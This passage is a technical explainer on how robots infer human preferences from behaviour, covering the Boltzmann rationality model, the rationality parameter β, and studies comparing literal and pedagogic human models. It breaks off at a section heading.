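# Simple and rich models of human behaviour in robots that infer what people want

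## How a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine works out what a person wants from what the person does. A programmer could instead write the goal down, which works well for chess (a win scores 1, a loss −1) but badly for housework. A robot carrying coffee across an office should keep the mug away from laptops without taking ten minutes over every delivery, but hardly anyone could say in advance how many metres of detour a given reduction in risk is worth. Most people could show the robot what they want, though, by carrying the mug themselves or guiding the robot's arm by hand.

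To infer a person's preferences from their actions, a robot needs an assumption about how people act on their preferences. Someone who carries a mug the long way round may be protecting a laptop, but they may also like the view on that side of the room or have failed to notice the shorter way. Researchers call this assumption a human model. It gives the probability of each action for each set of preferences a person might have. The most common human model treats people as roughly rational and is a single formula with one adjustable number. Researchers disagree about whether a robot would do better with a more elaborate model, such as one that includes known biases, limited planning or patterns learned from data.

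Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. It means working out a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from the behaviour itself, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

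### Rewards, beliefs and Bayes' rule

A robot rarely considers every conceivable reward function. Its designers choose a few measurable properties of behaviour, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning a whole course of movement from start to finish, and φ₁(ξ), φ₂(ξ) and so on for its features. Then

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₖφₖ(ξ)

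The robot is given the features and has to infer their weights, θ. In *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the features included distance from the laptop and efficiency, measured as the sum of squared velocities along the path. The larger the weight a person puts on distance, the longer the detour they will accept around the laptop.

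The robot holds a belief about θ, which is just a probability for each candidate set of weights, and revises it with Bayes' rule whenever it sees a trajectory:

new belief in θ = old belief in θ × P(ξ | θ) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. P(ξ | θ), called the likelihood, is the probability that a person with weights θ would have produced the trajectory ξ. The human model supplies this term. It is the only term in the rule that describes human behaviour, so the robot's assumptions about how people behave affect its conclusions only through the likelihood.

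The robot can use the same term, P(ξ | θ), to predict what the person will do next. It averages P(ξ | θ) over the candidate values of θ, weighting each value by the robot's current belief in it. The robot therefore uses one human model both to predict actions from preferences, when it has to stay out of someone's way, and to infer preferences from actions, when it has to learn. Much of the later argument depends on whether a model that is good at prediction is also good at inference.

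### The Boltzmann model

The usual likelihood goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom about choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Let p(a, A) be the probability that a person picks option a from a set A. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state the axiom as follows, for any smaller set B that lies inside A and contains a:

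p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

In words, picking a from the full menu is exactly as likely as first narrowing the menu to B and then picking a from B. An equivalent statement is that the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever else is on offer. (This fails when some of the options are near-duplicates of one another.)

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the rest of the derivation in a few lines. Let T be the largest set of options, and let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from T. Rearranging the axiom shows that the probability of choosing a from any smaller set S is v(a) divided by the sum of v over everything in S. Each option therefore has a fixed number, v(a), whichever set it appears in. If every option has some chance of being chosen, every v(a) is positive. Any positive number equals e raised to some power, so v(a)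 = exp(u(a)) for some u.

Up to this point the exponential is only notation, and reward has not come into it. The substantial step comes next, when the modeller assumes that u(a) is the option's reward multiplied by a constant β. With trajectories as the options, the result is

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ)) ÷ Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have taken. This is the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Economists know the same expression as the multinomial logit and programmers as softmax. Luce's axiom supports the ratio form. It does not establish that people's choices track reward, or that they do so at this particular rate, and a critic can accept the axiom and still reject the model.

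To compute the sum in the denominator, the robot needs a list of alternatives, which it usually has to guess. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, stress that the formula applies to much more than demonstrations because this list can stay implicit. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the alternatives are "off" and "let it carry on", and the robot can conclude that stopping had the higher reward. They also stress that if the robot guesses the wrong alternatives, it may draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible action.

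### What β does

The constant β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, reward has no influence and every option is equally probable. As β grows, the best option becomes more probable, and in the limit the modelled person always picks it. Jeon and colleagues point out that in this limit each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out any reward function that would have scored an alternative higher than the chosen option.

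Suppose a person carries a mug along a long route that avoids a laptop, when a short route past the laptop was available. The robot considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A the person cares about the laptop, so the long route has reward 1 and the short route 0. Under hypothesis B the rewards are reversed. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. If β is 1, the model gives the long route a probability of e ÷ (e + 1), or 0.73, under A, and 0.27 under B. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in A rises to 0.73. If β is 3, it rises to 0.95.

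| β | Probability of the long route under A | Probability of the long route under B | Belief in A after one long trip | Predicted chance of the long route next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The person did the same thing in every row, but the robot learns more from it when it assumes a more reliable person, because a reliable person would seldom take the long route without a reason. Each long trip multiplies the odds on A by e to the power β, so one trip at β = 3 counts for as much as three trips at β = 1. A high β also leads the robot to stronger wrong conclusions when the person slips. If a person who does care about the laptop absent-mindedly takes the short route once, the robot's belief in A falls to 0.27 when β is 1, and to 0.05 when β is 3.

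There are several accounts of what β measures in the person. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, connect it with time and information. They imagine someone choosing between printed QR codes, each of which pays out according to its number of black squares. With no time to look, the person's choice is unrelated to the payout. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and takes the best code. With a few seconds, the person can sample a few squares and tends to choose better codes, but doesn't reliably find the best. The same formula also describes someone who wants the best option but misjudges the value of each by a random amount, if the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution. Larger errors then mean a smaller β. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles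 for options that are good enough on average, with a lower β for a person who settles for less.

In practice, the researcher often sets β. Researchers cannot separate β from the size of the rewards using behaviour alone, because only the product β × R enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, still describes the Boltzmann model and a fixed β as standard. It proposes varying β so that the system learns less from comparisons that a bias is likely to have affected.

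### Choosing one action at a time

The trajectory form treats a whole journey as one decision. But a robot often has to interpret each step as it happens, and for that researchers use a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as where the mug is), a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before.

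In such a process the immediate reward is a poor guide to a good action. The first step of a detour costs effort and gains nothing by itself. Its point lies in where it leads. The Q-value of an action captures this by adding the reward of the step to the discounted value of everything that follows, on the assumption that the person acts in the best possible way from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of [the highest Q available in the next state]

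The definition refers to itself, but it has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. A computer can find that solution by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. The Boltzmann model for single actions then uses Q in place of R, so the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

The trajectory and single-action forms can give different probabilities for the same route. For example, a person might reach a fork where the left branch leads straight to the goal and the right branch soon forks again, giving three routes with equal rewards. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. The single-action form treats the two branches at the first fork as equally good, so it gives the left route one half and each of the others a quarter. Rawat and Rust attribute this difference to how the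 Q-value is calculated. The version above, which they call "hard", assumes that the person will choose perfectly later on. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, used this version. A "soft" version replaces the highest Q with a smoothed maximum that accounts for noise in later choices, and in the example it gives each route one third again. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2010, uses the soft version. The standard simple model is therefore a small family of models, and experimental results for one may not hold for the others.

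All of them make a rather odd assumption about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to know the value of every action exactly. The modelled person works out the whole future without a mistake and then makes random errors when choosing. Someone who looks only two steps ahead makes a different kind of error, which recurs whenever they face the same choice.

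### What makes a model rich

People who call for richer human models do not all mean the same thing by "rich". One meaning is having more free parameters, or numbers to fit. Letting β vary between people or tasks makes a model richer in this sense without changing how it explains human choice. Formal scores for comparing models usually penalise the extra parameters.

A model can also be richer in the sense that it includes more psychology. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people who plan with ready-made routines. A person crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though the bicycle would be fastest. If the person takes a taxi, a robot that doesn't model routines might wrongly infer that they enjoy riding in taxis. Cundy and Filan apply the same Boltzmann formula to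 routines as to single steps, so if the robot already knows the person's routines, the model need not have any extra parameters to fit.

A model can also get its flexibility from data. A neural network, which may have millions of parameters, can learn from records of behaviour which action tends to follow which situation, without assuming that people pursue rewards or making any other psychological assumption. Such a network can predict what people do, but it has no θ to represent what they want, so a robot cannot use it to infer what a person wants unless someone adds a link to rewards.

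The reward function can also be rich, whether the human model is simple or rich. The one in the Google Maps project had 360 million parameters.

Simplicity and accuracy are also different properties, because a model's accuracy depends on the people it describes and its simplicity does not. A one-parameter model may fit careful adults on an easy task very well, while a robot that uses an elaborate model of procrastination will misread an owner who does not procrastinate. A human model is misspecified when it does not match how the person really behaves, and this can happen with both simple and rich models. Predictive accuracy is how well a human model forecasts behaviour when the reward is known. Inferential accuracy is how well a robot that uses the model recovers the true reward from behaviour.

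The case for richer models assumes that these properties are closely connected. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that random noise cannot represent the systematic ways people depart from the best choice, and that accurate inference needs models of people's limits. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that a robot which wrongly assumes a person is rational can end up with worse beliefs than if it had learned nothing. Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, a robot using it cannot infer the right reward. They expected their own model, which predicted behaviour better in their experiments, to be better at inference too, but left the test to later work.

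That test is hard to run on real people. In their simulations, Bobu and colleagues chose the true θ themselves, so they could count how often the robot rated it the most likely candidate and how much probability the robot gave it. When people guided the real arm, the researchers had no known θ to compare against. They instead measured how much the robot's conclusions changed when they gave it different samples of alternative trajectories. A robot can reach the same conclusion from every sample and still be wrong about what the person wants.

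## The case for a simple model: roughly rational people with one noise setting

Researchers who use the Boltzmann model know that people are biased. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated several biases and warned against treating all human behaviour as noisy rationality. They still recommended the model for learning from biased people, provided that the robot first estimates β. The argument for the model is largely practical. A robot has little time to compute and few observations to learn from, and the Boltzmann model needs little computation or data.

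### A formula that robots can use in real time

A robot moving among people has a fraction of a second to predict where they will walk. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used the single-action Boltzmann model to make these predictions in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They gave the robot a list of places a person might be heading for and five possible values of β. The robot simulated 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. In a benchmark, a forecast for one person took about 8 milliseconds. The method needed no earlier recordings of people walking. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the robot moved among five people at an average of 0.7 metres per second. Lu and colleagues attributed some near misses to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. People also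 changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

The same formula covers many kinds of evidence, as Jeon and colleagues stressed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies their framework to six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. A robot can therefore use a demonstration and a later correction to update the same belief about θ. If each type of feedback had its own psychological theory, the robot's designers would have to work out how the theories fit together.

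The model also has a long record, and several groups arrived at it separately. Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe used it in 2007 in a psychological theory called inverse planning, which treats inferring someone's goal as running a planner backwards. Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached it from statistics in 2008 with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the average features of the observed behaviour, the Boltzmann distribution is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Ghosal and colleagues list later uses, including robots that navigate crowds and a system that predicts how a person will reach for things while working beside a robot. They also tested the model in a simulated car on a three-lane road.

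This record shows that engineers can build working systems on the Boltzmann model. It is weaker evidence that those systems learned what people wanted, because a robot can avoid a pedestrian without knowing why the pedestrian is taking that route.

### Why a person who pays for thinking would choose this way

Luce's axiom gives the ratio form of the model but does not explain why the exponent should contain reward. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) offers a reason. It starts with a person who would choose option x with probability p₀(x) without any thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to p(x), but it uses resources such as time or effort.

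Ortega and Braun make three assumptions about this cost. It depends only on probabilities, it is higher for less probable outcomes, and the costs of successive steps add up. When someone narrows their options in two steps, the probabilities of the steps multiply while the costs add. The logarithm is the function that turns multiplication into addition, so the cost of arriving at an event of probability p must be −(1/β) log p, for some constant β. A large β means that thinking is cheap. The person then chooses the probabilities p(x) that make this quantity as large as possible:

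Σ p(x) R(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second term is the cost of moving from p₀ to p. At the maximum, the person cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. This requires R(x) − (1/β) log [p(x) ÷ p₀(x)] to be the same for every option, and rearranging gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(β R(x)) ÷ Σ p₀(x′) exp(β R(x′))

If all the options were equally likely to begin with, p₀ cancels and the Boltzmann model remains.

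Suppose a person chooses between two routes with rewards of 1 and 0, β is 1, and the effort of thinking is subtracted from the reward. A person who picks at random expects a reward of 0.5 and subtracts nothing. A person who always finds the better route gets 1 but subtracts 0.69 for thinking, which leaves 0.31. The Boltzmann chooser takes the better route 73% of the time and subtracts 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the highest result possible for this β. On this account, some mistakes are reasonable because the effort needed to avoid them would outweigh the extra reward.

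An old difficulty with theories of this kind is that working out how much to think looks harder than solving the original problem. Ortega and Braun reply that the person doesn't have to work it out. They imagine someone who draws numbered balls from an urn until time runs out and keeps the highest number seen. The person follows a simple rule, but an observer can still describe the result with a formula like the one above, in which β corresponds to the number of draws.

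The derivation gives a rationale for the exponential form, but it also includes the starting probabilities, p₀, which roboticists usually drop. Someone who takes taxis out of habit might have a p₀ of 0.8 for a taxi and 0.2 for a bicycle, although the bicycle's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the formula gives the taxi a probability of 0.60. A robot that assumes equal starting probabilities will mistake the habit for a preference, the error that Cundy and Filan warned of. The derivation therefore allows for a consistent departure from the best choice, which the usual one-number version of the model cannot represent.

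### Choosing a value for β

The easiest approach is to fix β in advance. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier researchers typically left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. But if β reflects the effort of thinking, it should differ between tasks, because steering a robot arm with a joystick is harder than saying which of two finished movements looks better.

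Ghosal and colleagues therefore fitted β separately for each kind of feedback. They told a person which reward function to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer reward functions that the robot did not know. They tested this on a 10 by 10 grid of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours a traveller stepped on. They measured regret, the share of achievable reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred reward function. A regret of 0 is perfect, and a regret of 1 is no better than moving at random.

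With simulated Boltzmann choosers, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 when the choosers were very noisy. Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases. For demonstrations from a person who was both short-sighted and overly influenced by intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the robot knew the exact biases. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes, partly because the best β for one reward function was often wrong for another.

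Seven people then took part in a user study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrating deliberately difficult by advancing the grid six times a second, so that anyone who missed a keypress kept moving in the same direction. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference to comparisons (p = 0.34), which people already answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The sample is small, but the researchers had assigned the reward functions, so they could check the robot's conclusions against them. Fitting β this way would be awkward at home, because the robot would have to ask its owner to act out someone else's preferences.

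Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming a low β when the true value is uncertain. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the modelled probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Too high a value therefore makes the robot confidently wrong, whereas too low a value mostly slows its learning. But in one simulation, where people were far more reliable at comparisons than the default β implied, the robot asked for too few comparisons and lost accuracy as a result.

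Noise levels can also change after training. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict, from ten simulated choices between pairs of plans, three preferences about how a robot sets a table. A network trained on error-free choices got all three preferences right for 72% of error-free test users, but for only 17% of users simulated with β = 1. Training with a little noise (β = 10) gave 68% and 22%. Training at β = 1 lowered the score on users with β = 1 to 13%, although the noise levels matched. One likely reason is that such noisy choices contain too little information to train on. The result shows that matching the noise level is not always enough, but it does not contradict the advice of Ghosal and colleagues to guess low. In their work β controlled how the robot interpreted data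 it already had, whereas here it controlled the quality of the training data.

### Updating β while the person acts

A robot can also infer β along with the person's goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small flying robot sharing a room with a walking person. They reinterpreted β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. β can be low because the person is avoiding a coffee spill that the robot cannot see, rather than because they are behaving randomly.

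The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a spill the robot did not see, the robot that inferred β generally kept further away from them and reached its own destination sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the list, it kept about as far from them as the other two did but finished several seconds earlier. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the robot.

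*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to learning preferences. The robot keeps a belief about every combination of θ and β, and updates it with Bayes' rule as before. When β is 0, an action carries no information about θ, so the more the robot's belief shifts towards low values of β, the less it learns about θ from the action it has just seen.

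In the coffee mug example, the long route scores 1 under hypothesis A (protect the laptop) and 0 under hypothesis B (be quick), and the short route scores the reverse. This version adds a third route, round by the bookcase, which is the longest and scores 0 under A and −1 under B. The robot considers β = 0 and β = 3, and starts with a belief of 0.25 in each of the four combinations of hypothesis and β. One morning the person goes round by the bookcase because the floor is wet elsewhere, which the robot cannot tell.

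1. The robot works out how probable this trip was. At β = 3 the probability is 0.045 under A and 0.002 under B. At β = 0 it is 0.333 under both.
2. It multiplies each of these by 0.25 and divides by the total. The two combinations with β = 0 now have a belief of 0.93 between them.
3. It adds up the two combinations that include A, and gets 0.53. It began at 0.50, so it has learned almost nothing about the laptop.

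A robot with β fixed at 3 compares only the first two numbers. Since 0.045 is about 19 times 0.002, its belief in A jumps to 0.95, even though the trip was unlikely under both hypotheses. The robot that infers β also becomes more cautious in interpreting later trips. If the person takes the long route the next day, its belief in A rises to 0.58, compared with 0.77 if the odd trip had never happened. Fisac and colleagues let old evidence about β fade gradually, so one odd trip does not make the robot permanently more cautious.

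Bobu and colleagues show the same pattern with a real robot arm that knew about three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot inferred the right θ and a moderately high β. After a flawless computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot lacked, its belief spread across all values of θ and concentrated on the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask what the person meant, or carry on with its previous plan.

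When a person pushes on a moving arm, the robot can't do the full calculation in time. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β by comparing the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup nearer to the table, so the estimated β is high. If someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright, and the robot has no feature for tilt, the twist looks like an inefficient way to change the cup's height, so the estimated β is low and the robot barely changes its weights. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly learned a preference about the table and began to oscillate.

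### When the mistake is consistent

The main objection to the Boltzmann model is that β describes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many observations, while a consistent mistake does not. Suppose the person with the mug wants to be quick but has never noticed the short route, so takes the long one every day. The table compares this person with someone who always goes round by the bookcase.

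| What the robot sees | Belief in A with β fixed at 3 | Belief in A with β inferred | Belief that β is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long trip | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Five long trips | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One bookcase trip | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Five bookcase trips | above 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |

Inferring β keeps the bookcase trips from misleading the robot, but with the long trips it only delays the error. After five long trips, the robot is almost certain that the person cares about the laptop and is reliable, because a careful person protecting a laptop would behave the same way. An adaptable β therefore catches a consistent mistake only when no reward function on the robot's list fits it. A longer list weakens this protection. If the designers add the hypothesis that the person enjoys walking past the bookcase, the bookcase trips become strong evidence for it. Bobu and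 colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that only a lot of varied input from the person could overcome it.

Fitting β beforehand helps somewhat more, because the robot knows the true reward during the fitting and can see the mistakes. But the fitted value is an average over many situations. Suppose a person told to hurry picks the better of two routes nine times out of ten, and all the mistakes happen at one fork, where the person is wrong every time. If the two routes always differ by 1 in reward, the fitted β is about 2.2, and each trip through that fork multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the wrong preference.

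A defender can reply that the alternative is to know about the fork, and that a robot with that knowledge could use it without abandoning the Boltzmann formula. The proposal for training language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does roughly this. A second language model looks at each comparison and estimates the probability, D, that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The system then sets

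β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β drops as D passes it. A choice that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On a large set of questions designed to provoke biases, a model trained with the varying β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. With a fixed β, the figure fell to about 2% for all four values they tried. This is to be expected, because lowering β equally for every comparison still leaves the biased choices in the majority.

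The improvement depended on how well the second model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points relative to training with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The Boltzmann formula made it convenient to discount a suspect choice, but the system needed a model of human bias to tell which choices were suspect.

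## Literal or teaching behaviour: which assumption is safer

People sometimes depart from the Boltzmann model on purpose to help a robot learn what they want. Someone who knows the robot is learning from them may carry the mug in an exaggerated arc around the laptop, to show more clearly than their usual detour would that the mug should stay away from it. Like a bias, this is a consistent departure from the best way to do the task, but it makes the person's preferences easier to infer. The robot's designers have to decide whether the robot should expect people to teach it this way.

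Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two assumptions and produced the most direct evidence that a simpler human model can serve a robot better than a richer one. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A literal person acts to achieve the goal, with some random error.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, as in the ordinary Boltzmann approach.
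- A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what the goal is.
- A pedagogic robot, which some researchers call pragmatic, assumes that the person is pedagogic.

The pedagogic robot has the richer model, because it has to simulate a person who is in turn simulating a literal robot.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to infer whether walking on grass is fine, given that walking on pavement is. It watches a person walk to a goal that is equally easy to reach on either surface. If grass is fine, a literal person walks on each surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. If grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

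Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that grass is fine, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot's belief falls to 0.33, since a literal person might well have taken the pavement anyway. A pedagogic robot's belief falls to 0, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. If the person is a teacher, the literal robot has learned less than it could have, but its belief has moved in the right direction. If the person is literal and happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false.

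Each pairing's score in the table is the average squared gap between the robot's belief and the truth, assuming grass is fine half the time. Lower scores are better.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |

### Why one mistake costs more than the other

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings rank in this order for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The payoff can be the accuracy of the robot's conclusions or the reward it earns by acting on them. H₀ and H₁ denote the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ denote the literal and pedagogic robot, and U(H, R) denotes the payoff of a pairing.

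The proof assumes that each robot makes a best response to the person it expects, meaning that no other behaviour would earn more with that person. The pedagogic person only has to make an improving response, meaning that they do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. Then:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is an improving response to R₀.
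3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Together, these lines show that treating a teacher as literal, U(H₁, R₀), is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher, U(H₀, R₁). This holds even if the person teaches clumsily, as long as their teaching does not lead to a worse outcome than literal behaviour would.

Under the theorem, the pedagogic robot still ranks first when the person teaches exactly as the robot assumes. The theorem also doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two mistakes involve different people, and a designer faces the same people whichever robot they choose. In the grass example, replacing a literal robot with a pedagogic one lowers the error by 0.06 if the person is a teacher and raises it by 0.08 if the person is literal, so the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than 60% of people teach. The theorem does support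 the literal robot for a cautious designer who has no idea how many people teach, because both robots do worst with a literal person and the literal robot does at least as well with that person.

### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited online moved around a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point.

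In the literal condition, only a participant's own points counted. In the teaching condition, participants were told that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in the literal condition took efficient routes, while those in the teaching condition wandered across the safe colours and went back over them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the literal condition.

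Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are literal. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching even if its model of human behaviour doesn't include teaching.

For the two human models, Milli and Dragan turned to later work by the same group, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal model is the single-action Boltzmann model. The pedagogic model applies the same formula to a modified reward for each step:

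r′ = r + κ × (rise in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

The constant κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. With a large κ, stepping on a safe orange tile is worth a detour, because it makes a literal robot more confident that orange is safe. The 2018 study had set the models' parameters so that simulated paths looked like human ones.

Each robot began with equal belief in the eight reward functions, watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable one. The pairings came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

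1. literal robot, person trying to teach
2. pedagogic robot, person trying to teach
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

As the theorem predicts, the literal robot learned more accurately from teachers than the pedagogic robot did from literal people, a statistically significant difference. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot will learn more accurately from teachers than the literal robot will, but the literal robot was more accurate. That difference was not significant, so the data do not establish that a literal robot learns better from teachers. Still, the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage with the people it was designed for. Milli and Dragan concluded that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching.

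### Why the pedagogic robot fell short

When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore the difference between the model and real teachers. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching condition had behaved literally, so they checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition.

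They then simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

People might also switch between teaching and just doing the task. In a second simulation, the person followed the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the teachers as a group, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate when every simulated person had that value. But the best-fitting value varied a lot from person to person, and when Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person their own α, the robot's accuracy dropped to 90% again. The literal robot was again unaffected.

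Mixing in even 1% of the other model gave far better predictions of the teachers' behaviour than either model alone. One likely reason is that each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the things people did, and a small mixture removes most of the resulting penalty.

The mixtures explain only part of the result. At 90% accuracy, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real teachers it did not. Real people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify. They also tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it the mixture model. The mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses became no more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a human model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inference.

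"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" suggests making robots easier to teach instead of making them expect teaching. The test used one grid with eight reward functions and one model of how people teach, so a better model of teaching might have changed the result. But a designer would have to find that model, which may be hard, since cognitive scientists had developed the tested one for this very task.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, reports a similar pattern in simulations where the signal is a person's choice of which type of feedback to give. For example, a person may switch a robot off instead of correcting its path because every available correction leads through danger. A robot that assumes people choose their type of feedback for such reasons can learn from the choice itself. This assumption badly distorted the robot's beliefs and led to high regret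 when the simulated person chose the type at random. But if the person chose with at least moderate care, the robot ended up with nearly the right beliefs even when it misjudged how careful they were.

### When a robot needs to expect teaching

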